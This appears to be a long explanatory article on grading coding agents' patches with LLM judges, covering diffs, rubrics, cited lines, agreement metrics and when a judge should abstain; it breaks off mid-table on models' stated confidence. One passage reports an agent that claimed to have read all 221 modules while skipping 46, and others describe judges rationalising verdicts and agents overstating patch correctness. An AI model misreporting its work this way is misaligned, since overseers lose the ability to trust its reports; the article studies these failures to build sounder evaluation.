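# Grading Coding Agents' Changes with an LLM Judge: Rubrics, Cited Lines and Abstention

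## What the judge reads and what it must decide

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository (the files that make up a program), runs tools there and edits the code to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug. Tests can only partly establish whether the edit is good. For the rest, developers used to rely on people reading the code, which is slow and expensive, and researchers have begun to give this work to a second language model, called an LLM judge. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of such judges in software engineering up to August 2025, 26 of them from that year. Most dealt with newly generated code, and only five dealt with patches.

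A coding agent ends its work by submitting a patch, which is a proposed change to a codebase. The patch is usually a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, with a few unchanged lines around them.

### How a diff is laid out

A short example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to stop Django's login code from querying the database when it received no username. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the accepted human solution, which benchmark designers call the reference patch.

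The diff opens with a file header. Its first line begins with `diff --git` and names the file twice, with the prefix `a/` for the old version and `b/` for the new. Two more lines repeat the names, the old one after `---` and the new one after `+++`. If the change creates or deletes a file, `/dev/null` replaces the missing version's name on one of those two lines. Git, the version-control program that produces most diffs, adds more header lines for renamed files and changed permissions.

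Then come one or more hunks, each a continuous block of the file. The header of the only hunk in the Django patch gives its position as `@@ -39,6 +39,8 @@`. The numbers are a starting line and a count, as GNU's manual for the diff program explains: the hunk covers six lines of the old file from line 39, and eight lines of the new file from line 39. The first character of every line below the header is a minus sign for a removed line, a plus sign for an added one or a space for a line common to both versions. Only the hunk header carries numbers, so a reader has to count down from it:

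| Old line | New line | Mark | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 39 | space | `def authenticate(…):` |
| 40 | 40 | space | `if username is None:` |
| 41 | 41 | space | `username = kwargs.get(…)` |
| none | 42 | + | `if username is None or password is None:` |
| none | 43 | + | `return` |
| 42 | 44 | space | `try:` |
| 43 | 45 | space | `user = …get_by_natural_key(username)` |
| 44 | 46 | space | `except UserModel.DoesNotExist:` |

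The unchanged lines are context. A diff includes three on each side of a change by default, according to HAW Hamburg's *Unified Format*, a copy of the GNU documentation, and the person who makes the diff can ask for more. The old and new files are numbered separately, so a reference to "line 42" is ambiguous unless it names the version. Line 42 is the added check in the new file and `try:` in the old one.

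### What a diff omits

A judge that reads only the diff sees well under a thousandth of the code in an average SWE-bench task. In this benchmark, which set the pattern for grading agents on real repositories, the average codebase has 438,000 lines of non-test code in about 3,000 files, while the average reference patch changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

Sometimes a judge needs code from outside the diff to decide whether a patch is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy refused to create an ordinary point and wrongly reported that its coordinates were imaginary. An agent called CodeStory fixed this by running the check for imaginary coordinates only when evaluation was on. The human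 developers kept the check in both cases but changed its condition to test whether the imaginary part was actually zero. Both edits look reasonable in the diff. To choose between them, the judge has to find the definition of `im()`, the function that extracts the imaginary part, elsewhere in the repository. With evaluation off, `im()` returns an object that Python counts as true for any input, which caused the false error. CodeStory's patch left this problem in place and only skipped the check, so with evaluation off SymPy would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate.

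A diff also doesn't show what the code does when it runs. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a judge for patches that had already made a failing test pass. In five of its rejections, the judge mentioned compilation errors, even though the code had compiled and run. The rubric, the judge's list of requirements, had included a dependency that those patches did not need.

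The judge also doesn't see the commands the agent ran, the fixes it tried and dropped, or the tests it wrote for itself. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, argue that an evaluation should record which tests the agent used while revising its patch, because a test that guided the work can no longer serve as an unseen check on the patch. The finished diff may include such a test without showing that the agent used it this way.

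### Grading by tests

SWE-bench grades patches by running tests, so no judge has to read them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (changes submitted to a project for approval) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each human fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. The benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, along with regression tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass after it. The patch counts as a solution only if all of these tests pass. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*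 (2026) lists the benchmarks based on this design, including versions for Java and for tasks with images, and SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand.

Passing shows that a patch behaves as expected on the cases somebody thought to test. Researchers call such a patch "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that does what the task requires in every use of the program. The CodeStory patch was plausible but wrong. Such patches pass SWE-bench more easily than they should because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed and can miss damage elsewhere. Extra tests help. Wu and colleagues report that one project with strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. But *Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that tests can only show that a patch is wrong, not that it is correct.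 A patch that works may also be unfit to merge because it is badly written or ignores the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would turn down roughly half of test-passing patches.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human developer chose and the task text never mentions. An agent that solves the problem under any other name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, though this figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark from Scale AI, instead, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates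 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* covered in July 2026.

### The judge's inputs and outputs

He et al. define an LLM judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For a coding agent's work, the item is the diff, which the judge reads alongside the text of the task. The criteria are a rubric. This is a written list of requirements, fixed before grading, that every patch for the task must meet.

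One rubric printed by Shi and colleagues covers a bug in which the program reads a variable before giving it a value. The rubric states the cause and four requirements: the patch must initialize the variable, set it to a particular default, do so directly in the data structure's definition, and make the change in the named source file, with no workaround in the test. Their judge receives the bug report, the diff and the rubric. It reasons in writing, then returns one label for the whole patch, valid or invalid, with a short justification.

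A more detailed judge returns a verdict on each rubric item and cites the file, line numbers and quoted text that support it. If it lacks the grounds for a verdict, it abstains, explicitly declining to decide. Suppose a rubric for the Django patch has three items. The first is that the method returns before the database lookup when there is no username. The judge can mark this as met and cite new lines 42 and 43. The second is that a login with both username and password still reaches the lookup. This is also met, and the judge can cite new lines 42 to 45. The third is that the rest of Django treats the empty return as a failed login. The diff doesn't include the code that receives the return value, so a judge with nothing else to read should abstain.

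A rule fixed in advance combines the item verdicts into an overall result. Usually, some items are blockers, and failing any one of them fails the patch. If the judge abstains on a blocker and no other blocker has failed, the patch stays undecided and can go to a stronger judge or a person, which is called escalation.

So far the judge has graded one patch by itself, which He and colleagues call point-wise evaluation. In pair-wise evaluation it reads two patches and picks the better one, and in list-wise evaluation it ranks a larger set. Comparison suits an agent that has produced ten attempts and can submit only one. But the better of two patches may still be broken, so deciding whether to accept a change requires a point-wise judge.

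Judges also differ in whether they answer yes or no to each item or give the patch a score, such as 7 out of 10. A score can show that one patch is nearly right and another hopeless, but somebody has to choose the passing score before anyone can act on it. Two graders who agree about every defect may still disagree about whether the patch deserves a 6 or an 8. With yes/no items, one can compare the judge's answers directly with a person's and count the errors.

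### Counting a judge's errors

Shi and colleagues had three people label 115 patches as valid or invalid and settle their differences by discussion. Set against those labels, their judge's verdicts come out as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid according to people | 41 | 3 | 44 |
| Invalid according to people | 22 | 49 | 71 |
| Total | 63 | 52 | 115 |

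False success is the share of wrong patches that the judge accepts, here 22 of 71, or 31%. False alarm is the share of correct patches that it rejects, 3 of 44, or 7%. Recall is the share of correct patches that it accepts, 41 of 44, or 0.93, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, 41 of 63, or 0.65.

Accepting a wrong patch worsens both precision and the false success rate, but the two measure different things, and precision depends heavily on the share of patches that are correct. If a judge with these rates of false success and false alarm grades 100 patches, 90 of them correct, it accepts about 84 correct patches and 3 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.96. If only 10 of the 100 are correct, it accepts about 9 correct patches and 28 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 0.25, even though it is no worse at telling good patches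 from bad. Anyone comparing two published precision figures therefore needs to know what share of the patches was correct in each case.

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which the judge and people give the same verdict, has a similar weakness. In the table it is 90 of 115, or 78%. If 90 of 100 patches are correct, a judge that accepts every patch without reading it agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the errors.

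Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if they kept their overall rates of accepting and rejecting but assigned verdicts at random. In the table, the judge accepts 63 of 115 patches and people accept 44, so by chance both would accept about 21% of the time and both would reject about 28% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.57 with unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

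The judge that accepts every patch without reading it has a kappa of exactly 0, because its raw agreement and chance agreement are both 90%. Suppose another judge reads the patches and catches 6 of the 10 wrong ones, but also wrongly rejects 8 of the 90 correct ones. Its raw agreement is slightly lower, at 88%, but its kappa is 0.43.

Kappa treats the two kinds of error alike, so it makes sense to report false success and false alarm beside it. The Google judge's kappa of 0.57 doesn't show that in 22 of its 25 disagreements with people, the judge accepted a wrong patch, which for most uses is the worse mistake. If a judge may abstain, its coverage should also be reported, meaning the share of cases on which it gave a verdict, because abstained cases belong in none of the table's four cells. Without that figure, readers couldn't tell if a judge had reached a kappa of 1 by deciding a handful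 of easy patches and declining the rest.

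## The argument for fixed rubrics and cited lines

*judge_prompt.hbs*, a prompt file from the code editor Zed, gives a language model a diff and a list of criteria, with instructions to go through the diff hunk by hunk and return a whole-number score from 0 to 5. The model must write an analysis, but it doesn't have to cite any lines and has no option to abstain. A developer who receives a 3 has to read the analysis, and probably the diff as well, to find out where the patch falls short.

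A made-up task helps show what a stricter design adds. In a Python program, the function `fetch()` downloads a web page but ignores its `timeout` argument, the number of seconds to wait for the server. A coding agent must pass the timeout to the network request, keep the default of 30 seconds and add a test.

### Fixing the standard before grading

Suppose two agents submit patches for this task and neither adds a test. Without written requirements, a judge has to decide separately for each patch how much the missing test matters. It might reject the first patch and accept the second because the code is neater. Anyone comparing the agents would then mistake a change in the standard for a difference in their work. A rubric written before anyone has seen a patch holds both agents to the same requirements. It also keeps the rubric's author from tailoring the requirements, even unintentionally,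 to a solution they have already read and liked.

A rubric also gives the judge narrower questions, which can make its ratings much more informative. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations that language models had given for denied requests. When asked whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Explanations that would have helped the person get the request approved outscored unhelpful ones only 56% to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. When one of the judges was asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would reverse the denial, that figure rose to 96%. "Is this patch correct?" is a similarly broad question that makes approval easy, but a rubric can ask about a specific outcome, such as whether the caller's timeout reaches the request.

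*SoK* (2026), a review of rubric grading that draws on law, education and language processing, concludes that writing a rubric for the specific task improves LLM judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else. The evidence is uneven, and a single researcher who works on rubric judges rated it, so the ranking is one informed opinion.

A fixed rubric doesn't completely fix the grading standard, because the judge's general instructions also affect its verdicts. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges check single rubric items against the work of coding and research agents, then compared the verdicts with human labels. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on items that were met and items that weren't. On the coding items, telling the judge to demand explicit and complete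 satisfaction raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. A fair comparison of two coding agents therefore requires the same judge model and prompt, as well as the same rubric.

### Separate items and blockers

When the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each rubric item, readers can see which requirement a failed patch didn't meet. Someone who disagrees can dispute that verdict and leave the others alone. People can apply such items fairly consistently. Two groups independently labeled the items used by Peng and colleagues and agreed on 90.4% of them, a kappa of 0.81.

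Each item should contain one condition. If an item reads "passes the timeout through and keeps the default", the judge has no correct answer for a patch that does only one of these. Peng and colleagues removed such compound items from their collection, along with vague ones, such as a demand for "most up-to-date" information with no date to measure it against. About 6% of the rubrics they started from were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

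Judges still made mistakes on the remaining items, typically of two kinds. In partial satisfaction, a judge accepts partial evidence as proof that the whole requirement is met. It might accept the `fetch()` patch as tested because the patch adds a test, even though the test never sets a timeout. In requirement expansion, a judge adds a condition that the rubric doesn't contain, such as updated documentation. Separate items don't prevent either mistake, but a reader can spot both more easily in a verdict on one requirement than in a score of 3 out of 5.

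Sending all the items to the judge in one call saves money but lowers accuracy. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding items in each call, all six models they tested scored lower than with one item per call, often by ten points or more. Their judges had to search logs of an agent's work that averaged 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The drop may be smaller for a short diff.

Other evidence on splitting a judgment into parts is mixed. *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of questions about code repositories, found that checking answers against a checklist gave more stable results than asking a judge for a single score. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), however, presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement between judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it fell from 0.577 to 0.556 for text summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 for medical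 answers. The paper also tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics without human labels. On the summaries, the procedure increased the judges' agreement with one another but did not detectably increase their agreement with human experts. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is good.

The verdicts on individual items still have to be combined into one result, and an average lets passes on minor items offset a serious failure. Suppose a rubric has ten items of equal weight, nine on matters such as naming, formatting and comments, and one on the timeout. A patch that satisfies the first nine but ignores the timeout scores 90% on average, but it fails if the timeout item is treated as a blocker.

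Each blocker gives the judge another chance to reject a correct patch by mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the blockers that a patch has met, and its mistakes are independent, a correct patch passes three blockers with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. With ten blockers the probability drops to about 60%, so the judge would reject about four in ten correct patches. It would reject fewer if its mistakes tended to fall on the same patches, but it's still better to reserve blockers for essential requirements.

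### Valid solutions the author did not foresee

The main objection to a fixed rubric is that its author usually has one solution in mind, often the reference patch, so the judge may reject patches that solve the problem another way. SWE-bench's tests have this fault when they import a function name that the task never mentions. The Google rubric for an uninitialized variable required the patch to set the value directly in the data structure's definition, though setting it elsewhere might have worked just as well. The Zed prompt adds to the problem because the judge must lower the score for any change that the criteria don't mention, even if an unexpected solution needs it.

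The usual reply is to write items about what the program does and leave the method to the agent. For the `fetch()` task, an item could read "The number of seconds the caller gives reaches the network request." A patch that adds `timeout=timeout` to the call to `session.get()`, the function that makes the request, would pass, and so would one that passes the timeout in a dictionary of options. If the item required `timeout=timeout` in that call, the second patch would fail even though it works. Similarly, "a caller who gives no timeout gets 30 seconds" is better than requiring the function's first line to still read `timeout=30`, because an agent might set the default inside the function.

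The author can then try the rubric on several correct patches that take different approaches, and on a few wrong ones. Every correct patch should pass all the blockers, and every wrong patch should fail at least one. Google has people refine rubrics, and the coding company Cognition tests its own rubrics. If a valid solution the author didn't foresee appears after grading has begun, the author can still correct the rubric item, as long as the judge then regrades every patch under the new version.

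This reply is limited because no rubric author can think of every solution. *SoK* found no evidence yet that any judge reliably gives credit for defensible alternatives. Telling the judge to be lenient doesn't seem to solve this. When Peng and colleagues instructed judges to accept equivalent wording, five of the six models became less accurate on coding items. It is probably safer for the rubric author to allow for alternatives in each item's wording. If a patch still doesn't fit, the judge should abstain on that item and let a person decide.

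### What a program can check

A fixed rubric specifies what the judge should look for, and requiring it to cite lines lets a person check a finding without reading the whole diff. A program can do part of this checking by opening the cited file in the old or new version, confirming that the line exists and comparing its text with the quotation. This takes very little compute and catches invented files and misquoted code.

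Language models are better at copying code than at counting lines. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, models often gave poor line numbers for faults in student programs even when every line was numbered. The researchers instead had the model return the program with a marker on each faulty line, and software matched the marked lines to the originals. In Li, Zhuang and colleagues' *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a code reviewer built mainly at Alibaba, the model quotes the code it is commenting on, and software finds the line number by searching for the quotation in the new side of the diff and then in the whole file. If both searches fail, a language model tries to relocate the comment.

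If a judge of patches cites a line number that is slightly off, the number should be corrected, but the verdict may be rejected if the quoted code isn't in the file. A quotation that appears once in the file leaves little doubt about which line the judge meant, whereas code that appears nowhere in it can't support a verdict. The instructions for validating bug reports in *PROBE* (2026) include the same rule.

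How often models cite a line that exists depends on the task. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested model reviewers on changes that had caused real faults in a video company's C++ code. The models gave valid lines 90.5% of the time when they saw no line numbers, 92.7% when line positions came in a separate list and 91.1% when each line was numbered. A line counted as valid whether or not the comment was right.

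Line numbers helped more with finding bugs. The version with three reviewers and a model that merged their comments found 31.1% of the faults when lines were numbered and 17.8% when they weren't. Both percentages are multiples of about 2.2%, which suggests that the dataset held only about 45 changes and that the gain amounts to about six of them.

Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, checked a much larger set of citations. A coding agent had described 141 repositories and supported its descriptions with 3,547 references to a file and line in a fixed version of the code:

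| Outcome | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to a line of source code | 3,306 | 93.2% |
| Names a file but no line | 132 | 3.7% |
| Names a path that can't be found | 102 | 2.9% |
| Names a line past the end of the file | 7 | 0.2% |

In 27 of the cases with a missing path, the agent was trying to cite something real that has no file and line, such as a commit message. A more serious weakness is that only 230 of the 3,547 references were next to the claim they supported. The rest were in a list for the whole page, so a reader couldn't tell which line backed which statement. A judge of patches should therefore attach each citation to a single rubric item.

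A system can score high on "citation accuracy" even if its citations don't support its answers. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (Arafat, 2025) reports 92% for a system that answers questions about code. An answer counted as accurate if at least one cited range overlapped the code that the system had retrieved for the model. In about a third of those answers, the system had added the citation itself because the model hadn't given one. The figure shows only that the cited code existed and that the model had seen it.

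### Different claims need different evidence

The simplest claims are about something the patch adds, and for these the judge can cite an added line in the new file. If the claim is that the patch removed something, the judge can cite the removed line and its number in the old file.

The judge can support a claim about unchanged code by citing a context line, if the diff includes the right one. With only three lines of context on each side of a change, it often doesn't. In a longer `fetch()` function, for instance, the line with the default timeout could be well above the hunk. The judge then has to open the file and cite the line from the repository, along with the version it read.

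A judge cannot cite a line to support a claim of absence, such as "no other function has this fault". A diff is particularly poor evidence for such a claim because it shows only what changed. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested reviewers on nine patches that each lacked something necessary. Given the diff alone, a small Llama model accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the omissions.

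When the researchers told the reviewers what was missing, the share of 15 artificial omissions caught rose from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for the Llama model. They could give this hint because they had made the omissions themselves. A rubric can't help as much, since it lists what a patch should contain and the judge still has to find out whether the patch contains it. But it directs the judge's attention to things that are easy to overlook in a diff.

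A judge can't cite a line for something that is absent from the code, but it can record its search. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin required such a record for every negative finding that mattered to their results. It had to give the version of the code, the paths and patterns searched, and confirmation that the search returned nothing. They marked any such finding without a record as not demonstrated.

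The record should come from the command log, not the judge's own account. In one case in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported reading all 221 modules of a program, but the log showed it had never opened 46 of them. One of those 46 contained a defect that the agent missed.

The record should also state what the search didn't cover, because judges tend to treat "nothing found" as "nothing there". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had judges check whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of replacements. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught far fewer outdated documents than they had with the texts alone, even if the record indicated only that it listed no replacement. When the record was labeled unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to their performance with the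 texts alone, including the false alarms.

### A worked example

Here is a constructed patch for the `fetch()` task. It changes one line of the program and adds a test:

```diff
--- a/client.py
+++ b/client.py
@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@
 def fetch(url, timeout=30):
     """Return the text of a web page."""
     headers = {"User-Agent": AGENT}
-    response = session.get(url, headers=headers)
+    response = session.get(url, headers=headers, timeout=timeout)
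     response.raise_for_status()
     body = response.text
     return body.strip()
--- a/tests/test_client.py
+++ b/tests/test_client.py
@@ -18,3 +18,8 @@
 def test_fetch_strips_text(fake_session):
     fake_session.text = " ok "
     assert fetch("http://example.test") == "ok"
+
+
+def test_fetch_passes_timeout(fake_session):
+    fetch("http://example.test", timeout=5)
+    assert fake_session.kwargs["timeout"] == 5
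```

The rubric has four items, and the first three are blockers. The fourth isn't, because the task asks only for a repair to `fetch()`. A good verdict record looks like this:

| Item | Verdict | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller's timeout reaches the request | Met | `client.py`, new line 15: `response = session.get(url, headers=headers, timeout=timeout)` | The added argument hands on the caller's value |
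| 2. A caller who gives no timeout gets 30 seconds | Met | `client.py`, new line 12: `def fetch(url, timeout=30):` | The patch leaves the default unchanged, and line 15 now uses it |
| 3. The new test fails on the old code | Met | `tests/test_client.py`, new line 25: `assert fake_session.kwargs["timeout"] == 5`; test run: fails with old `client.py`, passes with new | The old code sends no timeout, so the assertion finds none |
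| 4. No other caller of `session.get()` drops a timeout | Abstain | None; the judge has read only the diff | Other calls may exist elsewhere in the repository |

The judge cites an added line for item 1 and a context line for item 2. The default happens to be visible because `fetch()` is short.

Item 3 is a claim about what happens when the code runs. The assertion is good evidence, but the judge can't be certain because the diff doesn't include the definition of `fake_session`, the stand-in for a real network connection. If `fake_session` didn't store the arguments it received, the test would fail on both the old and new code and prove nothing. Running the test with the old `client.py` and then with the new one shows whether the claim is true.

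Item 4 can't be decided from the diff. A judge with access to the repository could search for all calls to `session.get()`, read the functions that contain them and record the search. A judge without access should abstain. Since item 4 isn't a blocker, the patch passes with one item open.

Now suppose that the judge had supported item 1 with a different line:

| Item | Verdict | Evidence | Reason |
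|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller's timeout reaches the request | Met | `client.py`, new line 12: `def fetch(url, timeout=30):` | The function accepts a timeout |

The cited file contains the line exactly as quoted. But the line was also in the broken program, which accepted a timeout and then ignored it. The line therefore doesn't support the verdict, even though the verdict happens to be right. An automated check could catch this particular mistake by requiring any claim that the patch introduced something to cite a line the patch added.

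That rule wouldn't catch every bad citation. Suppose another agent wrote `session.get(url, headers=headers, timeout=30)`, and the judge marked item 1 as met, citing this line and explaining that the request now has a timeout. The line is new and the quotation matches, but a caller who asks for a 5-second timeout could still wait 30 seconds. Someone has to understand the code to see the mistake.

### The second reader

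A finding in the right place is weak evidence that an agent has found the problem. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave agents changes that contained a security vulnerability and matching changes in which developers had already fixed it. When agents reported anything on the fixed code, 92.3% of their reports included a finding in the file where the vulnerability had been. If any finding in that file counted as a success, agents would get credit for 74.9% of their reviews of fixed code. A judge that read the text of the findings gave them credit for only 63.3% of their reviews of vulnerable code. Some findings on the fixed code may have described other real problems, and a file is a much coarser location than a line, but scoring by location alone would still have credited agents with finding a vulnerability that was no longer there.

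An answer can also cite the right code and misread it. A human audit in *Know Before Fix* (2026) found one answer about a repository that identified the relevant functions but got the central mechanism wrong. It claimed that a class inherited from `Promise` and so would be evaluated automatically, but the class belongs to a different family of classes. Such errors were rare, and most of the minor flaws were imprecise details such as code references and line ranges.

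The second reader can be a person or another call to a language model. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a model-based check for code-review comments at Atlassian that have no basis in the code. The check reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 at an average cost of $0.009. Its assessments matched developers' reactions to the comments only 67% of the time, although a developer may dislike an accurate comment.

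Li and colleagues added a second model to OpenCodeReview that sees only the diff and the first model's comments, while the first model can search the whole repository. They limited what the second model sees because they reasoned that a model reviewing its own conclusions with the same material tends to confirm them. The second model may delete a comment only if the diff contradicts it, and keeps any comment that might rest on code it can't see. Between 25% and 38% of OpenCodeReview's final comments matched comments that experts had verified, compared with 7% to 16% for Claude Code's review command. The comparison tested complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the second model.

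A judge that accepts patches should discard an unsupported "met" by default because it may let a broken change through, whereas a reviewer that looks for bugs can keep a doubtful comment because a developer will read it and can dismiss it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that discards unsupported verdicts. After the judge answers, a program checks whether at least one passage supports the verdict, based on the judge's own assessment of each passage and its stated confidence. If none does, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". For claims about what somebody said or wrote, a second model call can also check whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and the date.

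For a patch, the second reader could receive the rubric item, the cited line and the code around it, but not the first judge's explanation. The question put to the second reader should be as narrow as possible. Asking "If a caller passes 5, does this line send 5 to the request?" would expose the hard-coded timeout, but asking "Is this verdict reasonable?" might not.

### Does requiring citations make verdicts more accurate?

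No published experiment appears to have graded the same diffs with and without requiring the judge to cite lines. The claim that citations improve the verdicts on patches themselves, therefore, rests on argument and on experiments with ordinary text.

The closest test is in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). A judge looked for errors in 166 answers that language models had written from source passages. In one condition, it read the source as plain text. In the other, the source's sentences were numbered, and the judge had to cite one for each error it reported. With citations required, false complaints fell 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

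The effect is modest, and the judge still made nearly three false complaints about each correct answer. The researchers introduced the numbers and the citation requirement together, so either could have caused the improvement. Their judge had to give evidence only when it complained, but a judge of patches must also give evidence when it approves. The experiment doesn't show whether requiring evidence for approvals would make a judge accept fewer wrong patches.

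A judge's stated reasons may also not explain its verdict. It may reach the verdict first, perhaps because of an irrelevant cue, and then write a reason to fit. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of the same content. They told five small models that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older method, but swapped the labels, and later revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict and a short explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. Telling them to reason through set criteria made almost no difference.

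The models changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases under a stricter procedure, in which the judge first wrote notes with quotations and no verdict, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. Part of the improvement may have come from ties, since a judge that keeps calling a tie has no preference for a label to reverse. With no labels shown, judges using the strict procedure declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the cases where the summaries were equivalent, while the ordinary judges almost never did. The study also gives no confidence intervals, and its models had only seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

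For a judge of patches, this suggests collecting the citations for an item before asking for the verdict. The order alone may not be enough. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the official grader for a set of medical answers, which writes an explanation before its verdict, agreed with human labels less than any other version tested. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined claims on which judges had ruled firmly one way despite evidence on both sides. When the judges had to list the evidence for and against before ruling, they usually wrote down the counterevidence and still ruled against it. Two open-weight models did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases.

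A program can guard against this last failure. The fact-checking system described above requires a verdict of "conflicting evidence" whenever the judge has assessed some passages as supporting a claim and others as contradicting it. Similarly, if a judge of patches lists evidence against an item, the program could escalate the item instead of recording it as met.

A reason can be good even if the judge wrote it to fit its verdict. Any reader can confirm that new line 15 passes the caller's timeout to the request, however the judge reached its decision. The greater danger is that a judge inclined to accept a patch can cite a true line in its favor and overlook another that breaks the program. The second reader should therefore check the cited line and search the rest of the diff for evidence against the verdict.

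## The mathematics of when a judge should abstain

After checking a patch, a judge can accept it, reject it, or abstain and escalate it to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the patch is to be correct and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a paper on predicting which of two web designs will win a trial, traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer back to Chow.

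### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the patch is correct. The expected costs are:

- accept: (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong acceptance
- reject: p × the cost of a wrong rejection
- escalate: the cost of one human review

Suppose a wrong acceptance has a loss of 20 because a broken change reaches users, a wrong rejection has a loss of 5 because the agent has to redo good work, and a review has a loss of 2.

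| p | Accept | Reject | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.75 | 2 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | Escalate |
| 0.30 | 14 | 1.5 | 2 | Reject |

Accepting has a lower expected cost than escalating when 20 × (1 − p) < 2, which means p > 0.9. Rejecting has a lower expected cost than escalating when 5 × p < 2, which means p < 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.9, the judge should escalate. A judge with nobody to escalate to should accept when p is above 0.8 and reject when it is below. At 0.8, both choices have an expected cost of 4. This is the highest expected cost the judge can face if it chooses the better option, so a review that costs 4 or more is never worthwhile.

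The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts 10% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones. The expected cost of escalating is then 2 + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × 5 × p, or 4 − 1.5p, and the range of p in which escalation is the best choice shrinks to about 0.62 to 0.86. With error rates of 25% in both directions, escalation never lowers the expected cost.

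Even a yes/no verdict gives a rough estimate of p. For the Google judge, p is about 0.65 after an acceptance, which is its precision, and about 0.06 after a rejection. At the example costs, the judge should reject patches by itself but send every patch it would accept to a person. On the 115 patches, with 3 wrong rejections and 63 acceptances to review, that costs 3 × 5 + 63 × 2 = 141, compared with 230 if people review everything and 455 if they review nothing. Shi and colleagues also suggest using the judge to filter out invalid patches before people review the rest.

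### Stated confidence

To accept some patches without human review, the judge must identify the safest ones, which requires a finer estimate of p. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing agent used the same model as the agent that wrote the patch. It received the task and the patch, explored the repository without running the code, and stated the probability that the patch was correct.

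| Model | Average stated probability | Patches actually correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
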